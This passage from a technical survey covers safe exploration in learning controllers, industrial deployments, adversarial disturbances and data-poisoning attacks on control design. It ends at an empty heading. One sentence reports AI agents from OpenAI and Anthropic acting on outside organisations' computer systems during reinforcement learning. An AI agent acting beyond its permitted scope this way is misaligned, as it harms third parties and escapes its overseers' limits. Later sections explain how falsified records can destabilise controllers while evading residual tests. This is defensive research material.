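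Choosing h is difficult. If an engineer used the 3-degree limit directly, with h(x) = 3 − x, the reactor would be allowed to reach a deviation of 2.5 degrees. The condition would then require the next deviation to be at most 2.75, but full cooling gives 3.25. The engineer has to account for the limited cooling power when designing h, whereas the predictive filter accounts for it each time it searches for a path.

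### How a filter changes the data

A learner behind a filter needs records of the inputs that reached the plant. In the example, the learner proposed 0.1, the filter applied −0.8, and the deviation fell from 0.8 to 0.08. Given a = 2.1, a learner that used its proposed input to estimate b would get −16 instead of 2, which would mean that heating cools the reactor.

Even with correct records, the filter can remove much of the probing. When the reactor is on target, it can recover from any input between about −0.91 and 0.91. At a deviation of 1.5 degrees, it can recover only if the input is between −1 and about −0.67. The largest probing amplitude around the middle of the range therefore falls from 0.91 to 0.17. Information about b grows with the square of the amplitude, so a step at 1.5 degrees can provide only about a thirtieth as much as a step on target.

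When the backup u = −x is in control, the learner can determine only a − b from the records, as it would under any fixed gain of 1. If the filter overrules the learner almost all the time, the learner will have little other data.

When the model is uncertain, the filter rejects any input that would be unsafe for even one plausible plant. Some of the rejected inputs can be the ones that would have ruled out the dangerous plants, so the uncertainty remains and the filter stays just as strict.

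### Exploring under a safety check and a cost budget

In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (October 2025) similarly criticize robust methods, including those based on barrier functions, because they guarantee safety in the worst case but do not actively reduce the uncertainty that makes them cautious. The paper combines a safety filter with dual control and sets a budget for the cost of the whole mission, which takes the place of a floor on output. Unlike the floor in conservative bandits, the budget does not limit losses hour by hour.

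At each planning time, the algorithm does the following:

1. It plans a backup trajectory for the rest of the mission. A tube around the trajectory contains every path the vehicle could follow, given the current range of parameters and a limit on disturbances.
2. It plans informative trajectories of several lengths, weighing mission cost against how much the measurements should reveal. Each one has to rejoin the backup at its end.
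3. It calculates a tube around each informative trajectory and discards the trajectory if the tube leaves the safe region.
4. It adds the cost so far, the cost of finishing on the backup and the extra cost of the informative trajectory. If the total exceeds the budget, it discards the trajectory.
5. It commits to the remaining trajectory with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, with a discount for longer ones. If none remains, it follows the backup for a short time.
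6. It discards parameter values that are inconsistent with the new measurements, then plans again.

Suppose completing a whole mission on the backup controller costs 100 and the budget is 110. After the vehicle has spent 20, finishing on the backup would cost another 80, and an informative manoeuvre would add 6. The total would be 106, which is within the budget, so the manoeuvre is allowed. If what the vehicle learns reduces the remaining backup cost from 80 to 65, the expected total falls to 91, leaving more of the budget for later exploration.

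The informative manoeuvres in the paper's simulations help a quadrotor learn its aerodynamic drag. Drag causes a deceleration of C v², where v is the quadrotor's speed and C is unknown. If the quadrotor can determine this deceleration to within 0.1 metres per second squared, a measurement at 1 metre per second leaves a range for C that is 0.2 wide, while one at 2 metres per second leaves a range 0.05 wide. Flying faster gives more information about C, but the faster path must avoid obstacles for every value of C that is still possible.

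Naveed and colleagues prove that the mission stays safe and within budget if the quadrotor remains inside each tube it commits to. They assume that narrowing the range of parameters never increases the backup's cost. In their first simulation, one six-second informative trajectory helped to reduce the range for C by 88 per cent. The mission's cost was 82.5 per cent of the cost of a cautious plan without learning, and the budget was 110 per cent.

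The second simulation had two unknown drag coefficients and a narrow corridor, and the safety check blocked much of the exploration. The planner generates informative trajectories without accounting for safety, and many failed the later check. The range for one coefficient shrank by 88.8 per cent, but the range for the other shrank by only 34 per cent. The mission's cost was still only 81.3 per cent of the cautious plan's, so improving on that plan did not require precise estimates of both coefficients. Naveed and colleagues propose accounting for safety when generating trajectories, which could produce more that pass the check.

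### What deliberate exploration adds

A cautious plan that never learns is a weak comparison, because a controller can also learn passively, from the data that its ordinary operation produces. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, added this comparison. They also tested a planner that adds a weighted reward for information to its objective, like the weighted rules for dual control. The budget in this version, called Dual-gatekeeper, covers only the predicted extra cost of exploring compared with the backup. The table gives mission costs as percentages of the cost without learning:

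| Simulation | Passive learning | Weighted information | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, first course | 70.85 | 91.26 | 64.13 |
| Quadrotor, second course | 78.20 | 81.52 | 77.72 |
| Quadrotor, third course | 78.24 | 80.84 | 77.19 |
| Racing car | 14.85 | 15.26 | 14.53 |

Dual-gatekeeper had the lowest cost every time, but passive learning accounted for most of the improvement. Deliberate exploration reduced the cost by more than about one further percentage point only on the first quadrotor course. In the race, the car had to learn the friction between its tyres and the road. A lap took 244.85 seconds without learning, 77.10 with passive learning and 76.40 with Dual-gatekeeper. Hard driving already reveals the friction, so the car needs little extra probing, as with other well-excited plants.

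The weighted planner reduced uncertainty slightly more than Dual-gatekeeper in all four simulations, but it did worse on the mission objective. In the race, it spent 71 to 76 seconds of the lap driving to gather information, depending on the weight, compared with 10.5 seconds for Dual-gatekeeper. Estimating the friction more precisely helps little once the estimate is accurate enough to choose a good line through the corners.

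Dual-gatekeeper never came close to using up its budget. It used nothing on the first quadrotor course, 0.81 of 12.98 on the second, 0.08 of 13.87 on the third and 0.66 of 8 in the race. The simulations therefore don't show how well the method works when informative manoeuvres would use so much of the budget that it has to reject most of them.

The racing car also had a weaker safety guarantee than the quadrotor. Its planner had no tube that was safe by construction, so it tested each plan in 1,000 simulations with random friction and disturbances. Each plan ended with a switch to a slow drive along the centre of the track, which the method assumes to be safe. The planner calculated an upper bound on the probability of failure from the number of failed simulations and compared it with a chosen tolerance. At the confidence level used in the race, the bound is 0.71 per cent if none of the 1,000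 simulations fails and 4.08 per cent if 22 fail.

Naveed and colleagues varied the tolerance on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.45:

| Tolerance | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Upper bound | Following eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0 | 0.71 per cent | No violation |
| 5 per cent | 22 | 4.08 per cent | Tyre forces exceeded the limit |
| 10 per cent | 66 | 9.45 per cent | Tyre forces exceeded the limit |

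These are single runs, so they do not give failure rates, but the two violations point to a weakness in the test. The simulations sampled the friction coefficient uniformly from the range that the car's measurements still allowed, 0.45 to about 0.58, while the real road was at the slippery end of that range. If most failures happen at that end, the real risk is well above the average risk that the bound describes.

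The guarantee also applies to only one planning decision, and a lap requires many. It covers the simulated time steps but not the moments between them. In both the flights and the race, the budget caps only the predicted cost of exploration. Naveed and colleagues note that capping the actual cost would require further assumptions.

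## Since 2018: learning controllers in data centres, factories and software

Safe sets, output floors and safety filters have mostly been used in simulations and laboratories. Programs have also experimented on some working facilities, usually with simpler protections. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes how a controller learned to cool a large Google server floor from a few hours of experiments.

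### Three hours on a server floor

Servers draw in air from a cold aisle and blow it out hot on the other side. Air handling units cool this air with chilled water and return it to the cold aisle. The floor had many dozens of these units, each with two control inputs, fan speed and a water valve. In the existing system, each unit had its own hand-tuned PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Because these controllers worked independently, some units could be nearly idle while others ran at full capacity.

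The new controller used a linear model with a time step of 30 seconds. It predicted each temperature and pressure from the last five readings and inputs nearby, the power the servers were using and the temperature of the chilled water. At the start the model simply predicted that nothing would change. To improve it, the program varied every fan and valve by a random walk:

u(t+1) = u(t) + v(t), kept between u_min and u_max

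Each v(t) is a random number between −Δ and Δ. Past records suggested the safe range from u_min to u_max, and the limit Δ protected the equipment from sudden changes. If Δ were 2 percentage points of fan speed, the speed would typically change by 1.2 points in 30 seconds and drift about 13 points from its starting value over an hour, unless it reached u_min or u_max. Temperatures along the racks respond slowly, so this drift changes them more than equally small changes around a fixed speed would.

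Three hours contain only 360 steps. But the floor repeats the same layout many times, so the units could share parameters, and every step supplied an example from each unit.

Lazic and colleagues compared this model with two others, and let each run the floor for about a day. The cost in the table is an index of fan power and water use, averaged over the times and units with temperature and pressure close to target:

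| Source of the data | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Records of the old controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| Certainty equivalence without probing | 3 hours | 140.4 |

The week of records was 56 times as long as the experiment but less informative. The old controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model could learn that relationship instead of the effect of the fan and valve. This is the same ambiguity as between the room and the reactor, but in a working data centre. Certainty equivalence had the same three hours as the random walk but was 27 per cent more expensive, so the accidental learning that often suffices in theory was not enough here. Conditions differed from day to day, but the random-walk model had the lowest cost in all four combinations of warm or cool water and high or low server load.

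The controller kept learning after the experiment, but updated the model only with measurements that differed from its predictions by more than two standard deviations of the noise. Like the dead zones of the 1980s, this rule kept long stretches of steady operation from spoiling the estimates. Lazic and colleagues note that rare conditions or gradual drift might require new experiments, which they did not try.

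Lazic and colleagues also compared a day under the new controller with a week under the old ones. With the same targets as before, cooling cost 94 per cent as much under the new controller. When it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly, cooling cost 90.7 per cent as much, so the paper estimates that the method could save about 9 per cent of the floor's cooling costs. Part of this saving came from running slightly closer to the temperature and pressure limits. When the water was cool and the load low, the old controllers were cheaper. Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure would need longer tests, but that the shorter set-up time is a clear advantage, since configuring a new floor by existing methods typically takes weeks.

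### Retraining every day in two buildings

A later system, BCOOLER, ran the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Luo and co-workers reported the tests in 2022, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes them. BCOOLER chose twelve settings every five minutes, including temperature targets and which machines to switch on, and each plant's ordinary controllers applied them.

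BCOOLER learned while it operated. Every day it retrained a set of neural networks on all the data collected so far, about 10,000 examples a month. The networks predicted energy use and the readings that had to stay within limits. An action was acceptable only if, for every such reading,

average prediction + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

Suppose the chilled water may not exceed 7 °C, the networks predict 6.6 on average, and their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. With α = 1 the action passes, and with α = 2 it fails. BCOOLER normally chose the acceptable action with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally one with less certain predictions. If no action passed, the building was controlled by its existing rules.

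Control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the existing rules for about three months at each site. Luo and co-workers discarded the data from the two hours after each handover, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller, and compared periods with similar weather and load. BCOOLER saved 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as well as the existing rules. This is stronger evidence than results from a single day on a server floor. However, both tests ran in mild seasons, and the savings were larger in cooler weather and at lower load.

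Rawat counts BCOOLER as a field test of reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data-centre cooling, because no public first-hand source shows that it uses reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. What a controller does matters more here than whether it is called reinforcement learning. The 2018 controller experimented on a live facility and learned from the results, while many industrial systems described as reinforcement learning do neither.

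### Factory controllers trained elsewhere

The ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt is a full-scale test site for industrial energy systems. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test on the site's high-temperature heating network, which has a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the learned controller chose one of three settings for each of these four components, from a total of 81 combinations. It had learned in a simulator and did not learn during the test.

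A rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, which in production was 45 to 85 °C. The learned controller resumed once the temperature was back in range. Another rule stopped the controller from switching off a heat-and-power unit within three hours of starting it.

| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real network, rules | Real network, learned |
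|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency, per cent | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the heat-and-power units, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In 90 simulated days the learned controller beat the rules on every measure except run length. Longer runs are better because frequent starts wear out the machines. Over three days on the real network, it did worse than the rules on all measures but emissions, and the temperature shortfall tripled. The trials were short and started from different conditions, but that is still a large deterioration. The controller never used the second heat-and-power unit and kept switching the store between charging and discharging. It had no forecasts of demand or prices,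 so it could not plan to generate electricity when prices would be high.

The engineers' calibrated simulator gave two-day totals for electricity and gas that were within 6 and 5 per cent of the measurements. However, several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests that they were compensating for something missing from the model. Lademann and colleagues think that learning on the real network is feasible but would need safe exploration methods that require little data.

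In *Intelligent Collaborative Optimization for Rubber Tyre Film Production*, Ruan, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested a controller on a working production line of the equipment maker MESNAC. The line rolls rubber into a film and trims it to width. Its gauges sit several metres after the rollers and knives, so a wrong setting produces waste before anyone can measure the result. Ruan and colleagues trained a neural network on production data to predict width and thickness, then trained the controller on those predictions.

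The predictions of width were off by 1.9 millimetres on average, against the factory's tolerance of 1 millimetre, and only 45 per cent were within tolerance. On the real line, the controller still moved the width to new targets in both directions without significant overshoot. This shows that it can work on the line, but Ruan and colleagues report no savings and describe no fallback. Their training method limits how much each update can change the controller, which stabilises the training but does not restrict what the controller can do to the machine.

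Both factories avoided experiments during production. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) call it infeasible, for reasons of safety and cost, to run a partly trained controller on a production chemical plant. They prefer to learn from historical records. Their records came from a simulated polymer reactor under conventional controllers with randomly varied tunings. The varied tunings make these records more informative than those of a plant that has kept the same tuning for years.

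Another option is to train the controller in simulation and then adjust it on the real plant. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that this can be safe, but their "real" reactor was a second simulation with a volume 2.5 per cent smaller than the first. The ETA test suggests that actual plants differ from their simulators in more than one parameter.

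### Learning from the users of software

Online services update their programs from live use far more readily. Rawat describes a system at Facebook that decides whether to send or drop each notification. Engineers first trained it on the previous system's decisions, then used it for a fraction of users. It made some choices at random, recorded the probability of each choice and retrained daily on the results. A conventional feedback controller adjusted the sending threshold to keep notification volume close to its earlier level. The new system performed about as well as the old one at first, and improved as its own decisions made up more of the data.

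The recorded probabilities let engineers estimate how a new rule would perform before they release it. If the old rule sent a notification with probability 0.2 and the new one would send it with probability 0.6, engineers count the observed result three times. If the old rule never sent that kind of notification, they have no results to reweight and can't estimate its effect this way.

Large weights make the estimates erratic, so engineers cap them. YouTube's recommendation system, which retrained continuously on data less than a day old, capped its weights at about 20. When engineers raised the cap to about 148, users' viewing time fell by 0.52 per cent.

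Exploration is easier in software mainly because a service has many users at once and can experiment on a small share of them. YouTube confined some of its random choices to 5 per cent of its traffic, and data from that slice increased viewing time by 0.07 per cent. An operator cannot test a different temperature on 5 per cent of a reactor. A poor recommendation to one user also has little effect on what the next user sees, while a poor input to a reactor leaves a deviation that the controller must remove. Engineers can also restore an earlier version of a program quickly, but they cannot recover a ruined batch.

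These advantages shrink when the system has a memory. Rawat simulated a shop whose customers compare each discount with the average of past discounts, and tried to rank six pricing policies from recorded data. One set of records came from discounts chosen at random, which would be ideal if every sale were independent. But random discounts average out, so customers' expectations stayed near the middle of the range. The best policy was to offer no discounts, which over time leads customers to expect none, and the random records contained almost no examples of such customers. A neural network's estimates from these records had a rank correlation of −0.04 with the true order, no better than guessing. With an equally large set of records from seven different pricing policies, the correlation rose to 0.70.

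The shop behaves like a plant whose state is the customers' expectation. Varying the discount at random covers all the discounts but not all the states they can lead to. The random walk on Google's server floor covered the states better, because fans stayed fast or slow for long enough to change the temperatures. Real customers may also deliberately change their behaviour once they realise that a program is learning from it.

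### Paying for experiments at Meta

Meta's advertising system places bids on behalf of advertisers, and a poorly trained bidder could lose millions of dollars within hours. According to Rawat, its engineers therefore kept the existing bidding formula and used learning only to adjust its couple of dozen parameters. To collect data, they took a fraction of the traffic for two weeks and multiplied each bid by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. Changes were capped at half the bid, but a change that large would be ten standard deviations out, so in practice the small standard deviation limited the disturbance.

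The noise reduced performance by about half a per cent while it lasted. Engineers then trained the new parameters offline on 1.2 billion recorded steps and used a simulator to help choose a version. In two live tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad impressions, the new parameters improved performance by 0.17 and 0.16 per cent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of whether the probing was worthwhile, if both percentages refer to the same measure. If the noise covered a tenth of the traffic, losing half a per cent on that share for two weeks would equal 0.1 per cent of one week's total. A gain of 0.16 per cent would recover that loss in under five days. If the noise covered all the traffic, recovery would take about six weeks. The bidder in service doesn't experiment, so the loss ended after the two weeks.

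In most of the cases Rawat reviews, production systems likewise confine learning to a narrow component and leave the surrounding controller or optimiser in place. At Alibaba, for example, a neural network chooses a target stock level for each product, and a fixed formula subtracts the stock already held or on order to calculate how much to buy. The company retrains the network about every six weeks. Compared with a simulation of the previous system, the full release reduced the time goods spent in stock by one to two days without increasing shortages.

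Narrow components and strong existing controllers also keep the gains small. Rawat puts typical improvements over existing methods at one or two per cent, much less than in many simulator studies. Nearly all the confirmed deployments are at a few very large companies, where a gain of a fraction of a per cent is worth the effort.

### What took the place of guarantees

None of these deployments relied on a regret bound or a proven safe set. Lazic and colleagues rejected the optimistic methods with √T regret as too slow to compute, and warned that many related methods can let the state diverge early in a run.

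The most common replacement was a fixed limit on each input. A program can enforce such limits exactly, but whether they also bound the output depends on the plant. Without disturbances, the room from the first section follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5u(t). If inputs stay between −0.6 and 0.6, a deviation that starts within 3 degrees will never exceed 3 degrees, whatever the learner does. In the reactor no such limit works, because even a tiny deviation grows if the learner fails to correct it. Fixed limits therefore suit plants that settle by themselves. On the server floor, the limits came from past operation, which may not have included every combination of fan speeds and valve openings within them.

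BCOOLER's test of each action is closer to the safe sets of the theory, but no proof supports it, as with the deep ensembles on the race car. The ETA factory's fallback is even simpler because it acts only after the temperature has left its range. A large tank of water changes temperature slowly enough to leave time for recovery. Waiting that long would not work for the reactor with limited cooling, which is already beyond recovery at 2 degrees, although its limit is 3 degrees.

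In software, staged release can guarantee a minimum output, which conservative bandits do by calculating confidence bounds. A learner given 5 per cent of the traffic cannot reduce total output by more than 5 per cent, even if it produces nothing, so the guarantee does not depend on an estimate of its performance. The guarantee fails if the learner's mistakes affect other users or cost more than its traffic earns, as can happen when an advertising program overspends.

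Operators also influenced what companies released. Rawat describes a Chinese hotel chain that reduced its pricing program's decision to a single discount, because managers would not have accepted a decision they could not understand. Lademann and colleagues expect similar resistance in factories when a learned controller runs the machines in an unfamiliar way.

All these protections depend on the designer knowing every action the program can take. A cooling controller can adjust only a short list of fans and valves, but no such list exists for an AI agent that can write and run code. In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their reinforcement learning after agents had acted on outside organisations' computer systems. Neither company had fully limited the actions its agents could take.

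## From 2019: hostile disturbances and falsified data

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that disturbances do not depend on the controller's probing. A cold draught, for example, arrives whether or not the controller has just opened a valve. But a second controller that reacts to the same valve, or an attacker who can see it, can produce disturbances that do depend on the probing. An attacker with access to the records can also interfere by falsifying them, without touching the plant.

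### When disturbances respond to the probing

Take the scalar plant under gain k with random probing, where each probe e(t) is +s or −s with equal probability. The controller can estimate b by multiplying each probe by the deviation that follows it:

b̂ = Σ e(t) x(t+1) / (N s²)

Suppose an attacker must choose every disturbance before the controller draws its first probe. Each disturbance is then equally likely to coincide with a positive or a negative probe, so the products of disturbance and probe tend to cancel over a long record. The disturbances make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. For example, a constant push of 1 degree per step holds both the room (a = 0.9, b = 0.5) and the reactor (a = 2.1, b = 2.0) 2 degrees off target at gain 0.8. With s = 0.1, the standard error of the estimate of b is 0.2 after 10,000 steps and 0.1 after 40,000.

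Now suppose the attacker sees each probe in time to respond with w(t) = c e(t). The closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + (b + c) e(t)

The estimate tends to b + c, and more data make the controller more confident in this wrong value. With c = −1.5, the reactor produces exactly the same records as the room. The controller would then raise the gain to 1.8 and make the reactor unstable, like the engineer in the first section.

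With probes of 0.1, the attacker needs to move the temperature by only 0.15 degrees per step to carry out this deception, much less than the ordinary disturbances in the earlier examples, which had a standard deviation of 1. The prediction errors look normal, and the signals are persistently exciting.

If no disturbance can exceed a known size W, larger probes limit the deception. When the plant starts on target, a probe of size e moves it by be, plus or minus W, so the controller can determine b to within W/e. With W = 1, a probe has to be larger than 1.33 to guarantee that the controller can tell the room from the reactor. But if the reactor must stay within 3 degrees of its target, the largest safe probe starting from the target is 1.

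The controller can still be safe without resolving the ambiguity. It can keep every pair of a and b that is consistent with the records, given disturbances no larger than W, and choose inputs that are safe for all of them. This never rules out the true plant, whatever determines the disturbances. The attacker can only keep the controller cautious, which reduces output.

### Control against arbitrary disturbances

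If disturbances do not follow a probability distribution, a controller has no expected cost to minimise. The classical alternative, H-infinity control, prepares for the worst possible sequence of disturbances. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues consider this too pessimistic in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019). They assume only that the disturbances are bounded, and they measure regret against the best fixed controller u = −Kx in a class of stable controllers, chosen once all the disturbances are known. The cost function may change from step to step, as long as it is convex. This approach became known as nonstochastic control.

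Their controller responds to past disturbances as well as to the present state:

u(t) = −K x(t) + M₁ w(t−1) + … + M_H w(t−H)

The gain K is fixed and already stabilises the plant. The plant's dynamics are known, so the controller can calculate each past disturbance from past states and inputs, as x(t) − a x(t−1) − b u(t−1) in the scalar case. It learns only the coefficients M₁ to M_H.

Suppose the room has K = 0.8 and a single coefficient M, and only the deviation counts as a cost. Under a constant disturbance of 1, the deviation settles at 2 + M, so the best coefficient is −2. If the disturbance alternates between 1 and −1, the best coefficient is +2. Choosing the right one in advance requires knowing which disturbance will occur. The controller therefore calculates after every step how a change in M would have affected the cost, and moves M slightly in the direction that would have lowered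 it. This works because the state is a linear function of the coefficients, which keeps the cost convex. The cost is not convex in K, so adjusting K the same way might never reach the best gain.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that regret grows as √T, up to a logarithmic factor, the same rate as for an unknown plant under random noise. Their bound also grows with the square of the largest disturbance. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) lowers the rate to log T if the costs are known quadratic functions.

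*The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (Hazan, Kakade and Singh, 2019) extended the approach to unknown plants. Its algorithm adds random probes of +1 or −1 to a known stabilising controller for about T^(2/3) steps. It then estimates the plant by correlating each probe with the states that follow, as in the formula for b̂ above, rather than by ordinary least squares, which can converge to the wrong plant when disturbances are not independent with mean zero. Finally, it uses the estimate to calculate the past disturbances and runs the policy of Agarwal and colleagues.

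Regret grows as T^(2/3) because, with general convex costs, the loss at each step can be proportional to the model error, as in the 2018 analysis of robust controllers. Chen and Hazan (2020) report in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* that regret of order √T is possible again if the costs are strongly convex, meaning they curve at least as much as some quadratic bowl.

In many plants the sensors do not measure the full state. Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan (2020), in *Improper Learning for Non-Stochastic Control*, obtained the same rates for such plants, √T if the plant is known and T^(2/3) if it is not. If the disturbances are also partly random, the rates improve to a power of log T for a known plant and √T for an unknown one.

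For an unknown plant, Hazan and colleagues assume that the disturbances are fixed at the start and so cannot depend on the inputs. Their theorem therefore does not cover the attacker who made the reactor look like the room. For a known plant, they state the √T result for disturbances that may respond to the controller, because the attacker has no model to corrupt. Even then, regret compares the controller with a benchmark that faces the recorded disturbances, although an attacker might have chosen different ones against the benchmark.

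### Starting without a stabilising controller

All these methods except Chen and Hazan's need a controller that already stabilises the plant. Chen and Hazan start with none. Their algorithm applies inputs so large that the plant's response dwarfs anything the bounded disturbances can do, much like the large probe above. It then designs a stabilising controller from the measured responses, waits for the state to settle and continues with the earlier methods. The regret is at most of order

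2^(L log L) + T^(2/3)

up to constants in the exponent and factors that depend on the plant. With strongly convex costs, √T replaces T^(2/3). L is a measure of the plant's size. It includes the number of states and inputs, the number of steps the inputs need to steer the plant to any state, and bounds on the plant's coefficients and costs. The exponential cost therefore does not depend on the number of states alone.

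Chen and Hazan also prove that no method can avoid an exponential start-up cost in the worst case. For every algorithm and large d, there is a plant with d states on which the cost within the first d/8 steps very probably reaches at least 2^(d/8 − 1). This holds even without disturbances and with an input that acts directly on every state. The formula gives 512 after ten steps with 80 states, and about 524,000 after twenty steps with 160 states. With 8 states it gives only 1, the cost of the starting state.

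This happens because the controller learns at each step how the plant responds in only a few directions, and it cannot counteract growth in directions it has not yet observed. The plant in the proof is also extreme. Without control, its state typically grows about sixfold at each step, and nearly all its directions are unstable.

Real plants often have many states but only a few unstable directions. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, showed that a controller can then learn just the unstable part, using a number of measurements roughly proportional to k, the number of unstable directions. Their analysis assumed no noise. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, extended it to bounded random noise with mean zero. When the plant runs without control, the unstable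 part soon dominates the measurements, so the algorithm can separate it from the rest. They proved that the state stays below about 2^(k log n) for a plant with n states. With 100 states and two unstable directions, this bound is about 10,000, ignoring constants, compared with 2^100, or about 10^30, for methods that first identify the whole plant. Growth by a factor of 10,000 would still destroy most equipment, and the result does not cover hostile disturbances.

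The amount of data needed to find a stabilising controller also depends on the plant's structure. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) shows that, for a broad class of plants under random noise, this amount grows at most exponentially with the number of steps the inputs need to reach every state. A plant with an actuator on every state is therefore easier to learn than a long chain with one actuator at the end.

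Chen and Hazan's bound is an extreme example of low regret without safety. The start-up cost is fixed, so the algorithm's regret per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, even though the state was exponentially large at the beginning. A less extreme run has the same problem. If the cost is the squared deviation, one excursion to 30 degrees adds 900 to the regret. Over a million steps, a controller could have that excursion and still keep its regret below √T, which is 1,000, but a reactor with a limit of 3 degrees would not survive it. Under hostile disturbances, the attacker can also time a disturbance for when the plant is closest to its limit.

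### Falsified records

In data poisoning, an attacker falsifies the data used to design a plant's controller, without disturbing the plant itself. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, studied an attacker who can read and alter the recorded inputs and outputs of an experiment. The attacker does not know the plant but knows that the engineer will use virtual reference feedback tuning. This method chooses a controller directly from the recorded data, aiming to make the closed loop behave like a given reference model.

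They simulated a flexible transmission and recorded 512 measurements per experiment. The sizes of the changes are percentages of the overall size of each record. With random test inputs, the share of falsified data sets that led to an unstable closed loop was:

| Change to the input record | Output record changed by 1% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
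| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

Adding random noise to the records, at 20 per cent of the size of the inputs, did little harm, so the damage comes from choosing the changes carefully. When the input record was intact, the instability rate did not exceed 0.2 per cent at any tested size, and Russo and Proutiere recommend strict checks on the integrity of the input data.

Persistent excitation protects less than one might expect. Russo and Proutiere prove that changes of a given size can move the controller's parameters less when the signals are more informative. Yet the highest instability rate was 88.9 per cent with random inputs, compared with 47.1 per cent with a simple step input. The attacker was trying to increase the engineer's design error, not to cause instability directly, so the two measures need not agree.

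An intact input record is not enough against an attacker who can make larger changes to the measurements. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who replaces only the stored record of the states. This attacker knows neither the plant nor the design method, and assumes only that the engineer will stabilise whatever plant the records describe. The attack is new because it does not require knowing the design method. Digge and colleagues write that earlier attacks, including Russo and Proutiere's, required a model of the plant, but Russo and Proutiere state that their attacker had none.

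In the false record, the scalar plant has a + δ in place of a. The engineer chooses a gain k that puts a + δ − bk in the stable range, between −1 and 1. The true coefficient, a − bk, equals that value minus δ, so it falls outside the stable range whenever |δ| ≥ 2. Suppose δ = −2 for the room. The plant then appears to have a = −1.1 and b = 0.5, and to need a gain between −4.2 and −0.2. Every gain in that range makes the real room unstable, although it would have settled without a controller.

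The theorem covers plants with any number of states and every linear controller that stabilises the false plant. For shifts smaller than 2, some gains stabilise both the real and the false plant, so whether the attack succeeds depends on the controller chosen. For example, an engineer who tries to remove the whole deviation in one step would give the real plant a coefficient of −δ, so a shift of just over 1 is enough to destabilise it.

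Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated batch reactor with four states, using a record of 15 steps. The design software indicated that the closed loop would be stable, but the actual loop diverged. The attack also succeeded with moderate noise in the data.

They argue that the false record is hard to detect because it is a valid trajectory of some linear plant. However, the false record in their simulation grows exponentially. If a plant settles by itself, its value of a lies between −1 and 1, and a shift of 2 always moves a outside that range, so the false record describes a plant that does not settle. An engineer who knows that the room cools down without control could reject the record for that reason alone.

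Data recorded while a controller is running allow another check for tampering. If the controller sets the input to u = −kx + e, where x is the state and e is the operator's probe, then the recorded input plus k times the recorded state must equal the probe. If an attacker has changed only the states, this sum won't match the operator's own log of the probes. The attack assumes inputs planned in advance, which don't depend on the states, so this check can't be used there.

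### What residual tests miss

Residuals, the differences between a fitted model's predictions and the recorded data, can reveal some falsifications. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, begins with a plant that has a = 0.7 and an input coefficient b = 0.5. If the recorded inputs are replaced with unrelated ones that have exactly the same statistics, the least-squares estimate of b approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

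An F-test, which measures how much the inputs improve the predictions, easily exposes this. With 1,000 measurements, the test statistic was about 233 for the genuine record and 0.15 for the false one. Larger residuals can also reveal falsification, because changes that are independent of the disturbances cannot make the residuals smaller on average and usually make them larger. To use this test, the engineer has to know how large the disturbances normally are. Falsification can also leave correlations between successive residuals.

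An attacker who knows the tests can avoid producing any of these signs. Russo altered a record of 500 measurements from a plant with four states, while keeping the size of the residuals, their correlations and the F-statistic close to their original values. With each relative change limited to 5 per cent, the average error in the estimated state matrix, which plays the role of a, was about 2, yet the statistical indicators showed no anomaly. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that a record is genuine, although failing them is a good reason to reject it.

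### How far the defences reach

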